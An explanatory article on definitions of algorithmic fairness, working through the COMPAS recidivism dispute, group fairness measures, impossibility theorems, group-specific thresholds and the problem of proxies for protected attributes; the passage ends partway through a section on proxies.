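# Definitions of fairness in machine learning, and what removing bias from datasets can achieve

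## What is in dispute when a prediction system is called unfair?

Fairness in machine learning is the study of whether computer predictions based on past records treat people justly, and what to do when they do not. Banks use such predictions to choose borrowers, employers use them to sort applicants, and courts use them to judge who can safely go home before trial. Michigan's corrections department also planned to begin testing a system on December 1, 2026 that predicts violence by prisoners, as Cartwright reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (2026). A prisoner's classification there affects how freely he can move and which programs he can join. Officials expect the forecasts to be about 30 percent more accurate than the present ones, but they did not explain in their announcement how they reached that figure.

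People call a prediction system unfair for different reasons. Some object that it makes more harmful mistakes about one group than about another. Others accept that its predictions are correct but object to the circumstances they are based on. Much of the literature grew out of one dispute, which began in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts. That dispute depends on a few simple fractions, so definitions of the terms come first.

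### How a model learns from past cases

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers. Each record contains facts the lender knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debts and years at the current address. Researchers call these facts features. Each record also shows whether the borrower later repaid the loan. This recorded outcome is the label, written Y, with Y = 1 for repayment and Y = 0 for default.

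A learning algorithm searches for a rule that connects the features to the label. In logistic regression, an old method that is still common, the rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

Here x₁ to xₖ are one person's features and w₀ to wₖ are the weights. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights, compares the scores they produce with the 10,000 labels, and adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels about as closely as this kind of rule allows. The finished model can then score a new applicant, whose label nobody knows yet. A score of 0.7 means an estimated 70 percent chance of repayment.

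To turn a score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.6, and treat everyone at or above it as a predicted repayer. The data don't determine this number. A lender that loses heavily on each default will set it high and turn away many people who would have repaid.

Questions of fairness involve groups defined by a protected attribute, written A, which is a trait such as race, sex or age for which discrimination is illegal or considered wrong. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. If 80 of 100 older borrowers and 60 of 100 younger ones repaid, the base rates are 80 and 60 percent. A model can learn this difference even if age is not one of its features, because other features, such as years at the same address, vary with age.

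The model learns to predict the label recorded in its data. In criminal justice, that label is usually an arrest, while judges and the public care about crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that reliable figures exist on who gets arrested but not on who offends.

### Four ways for a prediction to turn out

Once the outcome is known, every yes-or-no prediction falls into one of four cells. A "positive" prediction means that the model predicted the outcome in question, whether that outcome is good, such as repaying a loan, or bad, such as committing a crime.

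| | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome did not occur** | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
| **Outcome occurred** | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

Several rates can be calculated from this table, and they differ in which people the denominator counts. Rates calculated along a row divide by the number of people with the same actual outcome. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people without the outcome who were wrongly predicted to have it. The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people with the outcome who were correctly predicted to have it. The false negative rate, FN / (TP + FN), is the remaining share of people with the outcome, those wrongly predicted not to have it.

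Each column contains the people who received the same prediction. The positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of people predicted positive who turn out to have the outcome.

Even specialists confuse the denominators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of everyone predicted to have the trait, but that fraction, FP / (TP + FP), is one minus the positive predictive value. In the COMPAS case, this error is enough to reverse the finding.

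### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The tool gives defendants separate scores from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing a new offense and a new violent offense. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Its questionnaire has 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and some filled in by staff from criminal records, and none is about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the questions are used to identify needs and don't affect the risk scores. The company has published which variables enter each risk score but keeps their weights secret.

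In May 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which opened with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and dropped them when the owner's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later Prater was in prison for a new theft and Borden had no new charges.

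Any imperfect tool will produce a pair like that, in either direction, so the charge depends mainly on the statistics in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe wrote in its guide for practitioners that both interest supervising agencies more than low scores do. The table gives their counts and the rates calculated from them.

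| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had put 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent) in the higher-risk group. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone who was later arrested, was much more common among white defendants. The reporters also fitted a regression that held prior crimes, later arrests, age and sex constant, and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white ones to receive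 a medium or high score.

Northpointe rejected the charge. It objected that the reporters had misspecified their regressions and chosen statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates, according to equivant's summary of the reply, *Response to ProPublica*. The company wanted to start from the score, as a judge does, and compare how often defendants with similar scores were arrested again. Of the defendants with a higher-risk score, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants had a new arrest, so the rating indicated roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Three researchers outside the company, Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel, reanalyzed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to the Crime and Justice Institute, where Bechtel worked. The rates were also close at single scores. Corbett-Davies,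 Pierson and colleagues calculated in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016) that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of seven reoffended.

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their figures right, but they divided the same people by different totals. COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. They make up 45 percent of the Black defendants with no new arrest, but only 37 percent of the Black defendants with a higher-risk score. For the 349 white defendants wrongly flagged, the corresponding shares are 23 and 41 percent. So a Black defendant with no new arrest was about twice as likely as a white one to have received a higher-risk score, while a higher-risk score was slightly more likely to be wrong for a white defendant. ProPublica confused the two measures in its answer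 to the company, where it gave the 45 and 23 percent as shares of the higher-risk defendants. Northpointe could not have met both standards, because no imperfect tool can do so when base rates differ.

A better point in that answer was that fairness depends on whose position one takes. Judges are the tool's customers, and they find it useful for a score to mean the same for everyone. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to mark him as dangerous anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's.

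Barenstein (2019) found a flaw in the data that neither side had noticed, described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The reporters had dropped people without a new arrest if they had less than two years of records, but had kept people with a new arrest no matter how recently they had entered the system. The file therefore held 998 too many rearrested people. Without them, the base rates fall to 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, and the positive predictive values fall to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom the error did not affect. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's near-equality weakens slightly, as the gap in positive predictive value grows from four points to six.

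### The prediction and the decision

Somebody has to decide what consequence a risk score carries, such as whether a high score means jail. When people argue about whether "the algorithm" is fair, they often don't separate the score from that decision.

Choosing the threshold is already part of the decision. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates dropped to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, although the model had not changed. Far fewer people were wrongly flagged, but the ratio between the two groups' rates grew from about two to about three.

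The consequences of crossing the threshold matter at least as much. ProPublica reported the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin and had a plea deal for a year in county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. The tool's co-creator, Tim Brennan, later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have imposed had he never seen the scores. At a jail in New Mexico, a false positive means stricter housing for the inmate. The jail uses COMPAS to help set security levels, and staff may override the result for any of 14 approved reasons, according to Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.

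Two parole cases in Louisiana show how the same prediction can lead to different outcomes when the rules for using it change. The state's prisons use a risk score called TIGER, which researchers and officials developed to find out which prisoners needed counseling or classes. Alonzo Allen had a moderate score in 2021. The parole board heard about his work in prison, questioned whether the score was right, and voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 in a wheelchair, had the same score and a similar record, but he never got his hearing because a 2024 law had restricted parole to prisoners with a low score. ProPublica, which reported both cases with Verite News in April 2025, could find no other state that used scores in this way.

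Some complaints about a score are therefore reasons to change policy rather than the model. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested that courts might replace money bail with electronic monitoring, so that a mistaken rating would no longer put someone in jail. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anyone can judge a score's fairness without considering its likely use.

### Three meanings of "bias"

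The word "bias" caused much confusion in the COMPAS dispute because it has at least three meanings and the parties switched between them.

To a statistician, bias is systematic error, which makes a measurement or estimate miss the truth in a consistent direction. For example, the 998 surplus people in ProPublica's file raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36 to 45 percent. Arrest records may also be biased as measures of crime. The economist Megan Stevenson told ProPublica that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but that police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, so more Black people are convicted of drug offenses. A model that uses those convictions to measure drug use is therefore relying on biased data.

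In ordinary speech, bias is a departure from a moral norm. A biased judge, for example, treats people in ways a judge should not. Finding bias in this sense requires a norm as well as numbers, and ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about the norm. A score can be free of statistical error and still be unfair to someone if it is based on things that should not count against them.

Data can also record social patterns correctly. TIGER considers a prisoner's work history. People who grow up in poor communities have fewer chances of work, as Stevenson also noted, so their records show less work. This pattern may even help to predict who reoffends, and more careful measurement would not remove it. Whether a state may hold it against someone who wants parole is a moral question that cannot be settled by making the data more accurate.

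The cause of a gap in base rates is often unclear. In Broward County, the gap might come from policing, from real differences in offending that have their own social causes, or from some mixture. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and they treat the arrest data as distorted. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned only that rearrest may be a biased measure. Without data on offending, no one can establish that the gap in arrests reflects a gap in crime, or work out how large any distortion is.

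Three disciplines study what fairness requires of a prediction system, and they look for different kinds of answer. Computer scientists have mostly looked for a quantity that a system should equalize between groups or individuals. Philosophers ask what a decision-maker owes to the people it scores, and whether any statistic captures that. Psychologists ask whether a test measures the same thing in different groups, and what people accept as fair. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) traces the COMPAS dispute to this sort of gap. The parties agreed on how the tool performed but disagreed on what "fairness" required of it. One proposed remedy is to clean the data before training a model. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) tried this on recidivism records, aiming for predictions that do not depend on race. Deleting a race column would not have been enough. COMPAS never had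 one, and prior arrests, which differ between Black and white defendants, can carry much of the same information.

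## Which comparisons between groups have been proposed, and why can they not all hold?

ProPublica compared defendants who had the same outcome, while Northpointe compared defendants who had the same rating. Researchers have proposed many other comparisons between groups, but most belong to one of three families. An invented hiring round shows how the families differ and why satisfying one usually means giving up another.

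An employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, meaning that they would do the job well, compared with 20 in group B. The employer cannot tell in advance who is qualified and relies on a model, which produces the following results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified, rejected | 10 | 4 |
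| Unqualified, accepted | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 40 | 76 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified share of the rejected | 20% | 5% |

Supporters of the model can point out that a qualified applicant has an 80 percent chance of acceptance in either group, and that 80 percent of the people accepted from either group are qualified. Critics can answer that group A's acceptance rate is two and a half times group B's, and that unqualified applicants from group A are four times as likely to be accepted as those from group B.

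### Three families of measures

In the formulas below, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model accepts the person. The protected attribute A equals a for members of group A and b for members of group B. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group A that the model accepts. The condition after the bar limits the calculation to people who meet it.

Independence means that the prediction is statistically unrelated to the group:

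P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

For yes-or-no decisions, this is called demographic parity, and the hiring model fails it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to jobs and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections. The first is that an employer could choose carefully in group A and carelessly in group B and still pass, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without ill will if the employer has little data on group B. The second is that demographic parity rules out a perfect model, which would accept exactly the 50 qualified applicants from one group and the 20 from the other. The second objection assumes that the labels can be trusted.

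Separation allows the prediction to vary with the group only as far as the outcome does:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates, and with y = 0 it compares false positive rates. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it suits decisions in which people with Y = 1 are the ones who merit the benefit. The reasoning is that people who would do the job well, or repay the loan, should have the same chance of getting the job or loan whatever their group. A perfect model always satisfies both definitions. The hiring model satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

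Sufficiency exchanges the places of prediction and outcome. Among people with the same prediction, the outcome should not depend on the group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b), for ŷ = 1 and ŷ = 0

Predictive parity usually means only the condition for ŷ = 1, equal positive predictive value. Some papers, including *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026), use the name for both conditions. The hiring model has predictive parity in the usual sense but fails full sufficiency, because 20 percent of the rejected applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 5 percent in group B.

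When a model produces a score S rather than a yes or no, sufficiency has to hold at every value of the score. Calibration within groups also requires the score to equal the probability of the outcome, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s in each group. The argument for calibration is that if 0.6 meant one thing for Black defendants and another for white ones, judges would have an incentive to consider race when interpreting it, as Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Fairness and Calibration*.

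### What it costs to equalize each rate

Suppose the employer wants equal acceptance rates. It can accept 30 more people from group B, but only four qualified ones remain there, so at most 20 of the 50 people accepted from that group, or 40 percent, would be qualified. Alternatively, the employer can turn away 30 of the 50 people it had accepted from group A. If it picks them at random, 24 of them will be qualified on average. It then accepts 20 people from each group, including 16 qualified people from each, so demographic parity and predictive parity both hold. But a qualified applicant's chance of acceptance is now 32 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B.

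Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The employer would need a model that is better at recognizing unqualified applicants in group A to cut that group's false positive rate to 5 percent without rejecting more qualified people. With its current model, it can instead raise group B's rate to 20 percent through a lottery that accepts 96 percent of the group B applicants the model recommends and 16 percent of the rest. On average, the lottery accepts 16 qualified and 16 unqualified people. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent, but only half of the people accepted from group B are qualified, compared with 80 percent in group A. The employer makes 12 more bad hires, and anyone who knows the rule has a statistical reason to expect less of a new colleague from group B.

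These predictions cannot satisfy full sufficiency. Group A's rejected pool is 20 percent qualified, and rejecting some of the accepted applicants would only raise that share. Group B as a whole is 20 percent qualified, so if its accepted applicants are better than average, its rejected pool must be below 20 percent. A more accurate model for group A could achieve sufficiency by accepting 48 qualified and 12 unqualified people, which would make the rejected pool 5 percent qualified in both groups. But the true positive rate in group A would then be 96 percent, so equal opportunity would fail.

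### Why the false positive rates have to differ

Chouldechova showed that these trade-offs follow from a relation between the rates themselves. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the model accepts TPR × pN of them. It also accepts FPR × (1 − p)N of the unqualified ones. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong acceptances for every right one. Therefore

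FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN

and dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 percent for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the entire gap comes from p/(1 − p), the odds that a random member of the group is qualified. With the COMPAS base rates of 51 and 39 percent, that factor alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

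The equation does not depend on how the model works, so better programming cannot get around it. If PPV and TPR are equal across groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates differ too, unless they are zero. They are zero only if the model never accepts an unqualified person or accepts no one who is qualified.

A similar calculation applies to demographic parity. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the acceptance rates differ by

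(p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR)

After the lottery in group B, this is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 points, which matches the gap between 50 and 32 percent. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, an unqualified applicant is as likely to get the job as a qualified one, so the model is useless.

### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the problem also arises when decision-makers receive scores and make the yes-or-no decision themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, an equal average score for people with the outcome in each group, and an equal average score for people without it. The two conditions on average scores correspond to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

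The proof is short. Take everyone in a group with a score of 0.7. By calibration, 70 percent of them have the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. The same is true at every other score, so the average score in the whole group equals its base rate p. Now let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Since these people make up shares p and 1 − p of the group,

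p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

which can be rearranged as

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, this equation must hold for two different values of p/(1 − p), which requires y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone without it a score of 0, so prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and there is no conflict.

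In the hiring example, one can treat the model's decisions as calibrated scores. Accepted applicants score 0.8 in both groups, while rejected applicants score 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. Qualified applicants then have nearly equal average scores, 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B, but unqualified applicants average 0.32 in group A and 0.09 in group B.

The first step of the proof also shows that calibration and independence cannot both hold when base rates differ. Under calibration, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. This is true whether people or computers produce the scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that the same criticisms apply to a system of human decision-makers.

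### How one threshold produces unequal error rates

Suppose the scores in the hiring example are as accurate as possible. In group A, 50 applicants have an 80 percent chance of being qualified and 50 have a 20 percent chance. In group B, 20 have an 80 percent chance and 80 have a 5 percent chance. The employer ignores group membership and accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.5. The expected results match the table, with false positive rates of 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B, even though the employer treats people with the same score alike.

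The comparisons can conflict even when groups have the same base rate. In a hypothetical group C, 50 applicants have a 60 percent chance of being qualified and 50 have a 40 percent chance. The base rate is 50 percent, as in group A, and the same threshold again admits half of the applicants. The admitted applicants include 30 qualified and 20 unqualified people, so the true positive rate is 60 percent and the false positive rate is 40 percent, compared with 80 and 20 percent in group A.

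Researchers call this infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold. One would check whether an employer holds two groups to different standards by looking at the people who only just got in. Error rates average over everyone, including people far above or below the threshold, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence of a double standard.

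The same effect can violate predictive parity. Group C's scores are calibrated, but only 60 percent of the people accepted from it are qualified, against 80 percent in group A. Groups A and B matched because everyone above the threshold had the same score. Benger and Ligett stress that this happens even with scores that equal the true probabilities. Decisions made by applying a single threshold to a score always preserve independence or separation if the score satisfies it, but they usually don't preserve sufficiency.

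But infra-marginality doesn't fully justify the gap, because the spread of scores depends partly on what the employer knows. If the application form collected more relevant information, an applicant in group C with a score of 0.6 might deserve 0.95 or 0.1. Scores that cluster in the middle may mean that the employer has poor information about a group, which hurts the group's qualified members.

### A separate threshold for each group

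Hardt and colleagues proposed to shift that burden to the decision-maker. Their method changes only how the trained model's scores become decisions. For equal opportunity, the decision-maker chooses a threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Equalized odds is harder because moving a threshold changes the true and false positive rates together, and a pair of rates produced by a threshold in one group may not match any single threshold in the other. In that case, the decision-maker uses two thresholds in a group, accepting everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one and drawing lots for those in between. The 96 and 16 percent lottery applies the same idea to a model that gives only a yes or no.

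They tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. A borrower counted as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers avoid default, which means that lending to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good borrower. They then calculated the most profitable policy under each rule.

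| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | One for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One for each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two for each group, with a lottery in between | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One for each group | 69.8% |

With the race-blind threshold, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. The scores also predicted default less accurately for the minority groups than for white borrowers, so the gap did not come from base rates alone. Under demographic parity, Black non-defaulters were instead more likely to qualify than others.

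Equalized odds costs a lender more than equal opportunity because the lender has to treat every group as if its scores were no more informative than those of the group that is hardest to predict. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the lender loses money until it learns more about the group it predicts badly. With a race-blind threshold, the lender has little reason to do so if that group is small.

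The percentages show the order of the rules better than their actual cost. The researchers counted a default on any account because this made the differences easier to see. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best rates, the default rate was 18 percent on any account but about 2 percent on an individual new loan. Group thresholds also have a drawback for individuals, since two people with the same score can receive different answers because of their race, and the lottery can give different answers even to two people with the same score and race.

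### How tightly the theorems bind in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people would insist on, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If their three conditions hold with only a small error, then either prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates must be nearly equal. The smaller the permitted error, the closer prediction must be to perfect or the base rates to equal. This leaves open how imperfect prediction can be, and how much base rates can differ, if one accepts a gap of, say, five percentage points.

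In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found many ways for two groups to have approximately equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values. They counted the possible combinations of these measures in steps of one percentage point. Across all the base rates they tried, 3,640 combinations satisfied exact equality, all of them for groups with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, there were 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, there were still many when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were close to 50 percent.

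This follows from Chouldechova's equation. If 40 of the applicants in group B were qualified instead of 20, and the other two rates stayed at 80 percent, the false positive rates would be 20 percent in group A and 13 percent in group B. Letting the other two rates differ by a few points would then bring all three gaps below five points. With only 20 qualified applicants in group B, at least one gap would exceed five points at this level of accuracy.

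The researchers also examined real data on school exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other topics. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute, they used an optimization program to search for a set of people to select that kept all three gaps small without lowering precision. The search failed completely in only three cases. One was a German-language exam taken by Ukrainian students, for which the base rates were 27 percent in rural areas and 9 percent in urban ones.

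This result gives only limited support for fairness in practice, because the program was given everyone's true outcome when it made its selection. The result proves that suitable selections exist, but a model that has only the features may be unable to find them. Bell and colleagues leave finding them as an open problem. A fixed tolerance in percentage points can also allow large relative differences when the rates are low. False positive rates of 1 and 5 percent are within a five-point tolerance, but people in one group suffer the error five times as often as people in the other.

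Pleiss and colleagues instead kept calibration exact and gave up one of the two conditions on average scores. Withholding information can sometimes satisfy the other. In the hiring example, qualified applicants average 0.68 in group A and 0.65 in group B. The employer could pick a sixth of group A's applicants at random, ignore their applications and give each the group average of 0.5. The scores would remain calibrated, and qualified applicants would average 0.65 in both groups. But the average for unqualified applicants in group A would rise from 0.32 to 0.35, further from group B's 0.09.

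This method cannot equalize the scores of unqualified applicants. Even if the employer ignored every application from group B and gave all of that group's applicants a score of 0.2, that would still be below 0.32. The researchers had the same problem when they tried to equalize false positives in the COMPAS data. They proved that no other method makes fewer errors, as long as the scores for the worse-predicted group cannot be improved. They also doubted that courts or hospitals would accept a procedure that discards information about randomly chosen people.

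Another approach is to require calibration for the scores and equal error rates for the decisions. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out in 2021 when this is possible, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). In the lottery for group B, for example, the scores stay calibrated and the decisions satisfy equalized odds. This suits a court that wants meaningful scores and equal error rates, but the decisions still violate predictive parity. The same paper describes work by Jung and colleagues, who dropped the assumption that behavior is fixed. In their model, people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to the decision rule. If the available evidence is equally informative about both groups, the rule that minimizes crime in this model also equalizes the error rates.

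In 2026, Benger and Ligett found the most accurate decisions that satisfy full sufficiency, using randomized rules that differ by group. No such rule exists for the hiring example, but finer scores can make one possible. They also identified the rule closest to equalized odds among those that satisfy sufficiency, and it was often about as accurate as the most accurate one.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, studied the conflict between independence and separation. They proved that for yes-or-no decisions

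|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in acceptance rates + gap in error rates) / (gap in base rates)

where the gap in error rates is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. The left side measures how well the decisions distinguish qualified from unqualified people. After the lottery, the employer sits exactly on this limit, since 0.6 = (0.18 + 0) / 0.3. It could halve the 18-point gap in acceptance rates and keep equalized odds by rejecting a random half of all applicants unread, but then TPR − FPR would fall to 0.3. When base rates are close, the limit is much looser.

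They also computed the best possible decisions on the COMPAS data and two income datasets. In all 30 trials, requiring exact equalized odds reduced accuracy only for the group that was easier to predict. The lottery likewise leaves group A's results unchanged and makes group B's decisions less accurate.

A gap between groups may be due to chance, so one should also check for this before trading accuracy for equality. Group B has only 20 qualified applicants, so its observed true positive rate of 80 percent is compatible with a long-run rate of about 58 to 92 percent. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard measures often flag small groups because of such noise and miss real gaps in larger ones, and recommends statistical tests that account for group size. The problem is worst for groups defined by a combination of attributes,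 such as older Black women, because the data include few people in each.

### What group measures cannot detect

Satisfying a finite number of measures does not prove that a system is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola treat the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each measure as a direction in that space. A measure shows no difference if its direction is at right angles to the arrow. Any finite list of measures leaves some directions unchecked, so two groups can match on every listed measure and still differ on another, such as one that points along the arrow. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

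The theorem depends on a very strict idea of fairness that treats any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation. If applicants in group A tended to send their forms in the morning and those in group B in the afternoon, and the data recorded the time, some measure would detect the difference, though nobody would be wronged. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that every system is unfair. It does mean that a company cannot certify its model as fair by passing a list of tests, and the researchers recommend choosing a few criteria that matter to the people affected.

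Hardt and colleagues showed that measures based only on group, outcome and score cannot always distinguish objectionable predictions from acceptable ones, however many such measures are used. They constructed two imaginary lenders. The first considers an applicant's financial activity and also something that merely reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. Using the language makes the predictions more accurate because the groups repay at different rates, but it amounts to profiling. The second considers only wealth, which directly affects whether people can repay and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object to the profiling but not to the use of wealth. Yet the researchers chose the numbers so that group, outcome and score are related in exactly the same way in both cases. Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration therefore each give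 the same result for both lenders. Telling the lenders apart requires knowing what the features mean and how they come to be connected with the group and the outcome.

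## Can fairness be defined for individuals or by cause instead?

Anyone who objects to only one of the two imaginary lenders must object to how that lender reaches its predictions. The simplest rule for how predictions are made is to leave the protected attribute out of the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. This rule wouldn't stop the profiling lender, which could use the language an applicant speaks at home as a proxy for their group.

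### Leaving the protected attribute out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a lender whose data contain postcodes but no racial labels. Because of housing segregation, a postcode reveals a good deal about a borrower's race. Suppose that 80 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants live in a postcode where most borrowers repay, and that everyone else lives in one where fewer do. A model that accepts only people from the first postcode will accept 80 percent of the white applicants and 20 percent of the Black ones. If the data also include first names, schools and shopping habits, the model can sort people by race even more closely.

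Unawareness is easy to explain, and it stops a lender from openly marking people down for their race. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) acknowledges this second benefit but judges the rule insufficient. Unawareness also appeals to people outside the field. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants wrote their own criteria for a fair system, and nine of them wrote a total of ten criteria that kept certain features out of training. One wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and a feature about telephones, which is not a protected attribute. So these participants wanted something broader than unawareness, and their support doesn't show that unawareness leads to fairer outcomes.

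Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, recommend the opposite policy. They would first train a model on every relevant variable, including sensitive ones, because leaving some out can hide patterns in minority groups and make unfairness harder to assess. A lender could still assess unfairness by recording race for audits without letting the model use it, but the loss of information is harder to avoid. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) also notes that excluding group membership loses information. It describes a stricter rule called suppression, which also removes features that correlate closely with the protected attribute. Suppression loses even more information, and someone has to decide which features to remove.

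### What counts as a proxy

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out four accounts of what makes a feature a proxy, and they disagree even about the postcode.

Suppression relies on the statistical fit account, which defines a proxy as any feature that correlates strongly with the protected attribute. This account doesn't specify how strong the correlation must be, or whether the feature must predict the attribute or the reverse. Nearly all graduates of women's colleges are women, but most women did not attend one. The US Supreme Court faced a similar pattern in 1979, in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*. Almost all veterans were men, but non-veterans included both men and women. Partly for that reason, the court declined to treat a hiring preference for veterans as a proxy for sex.

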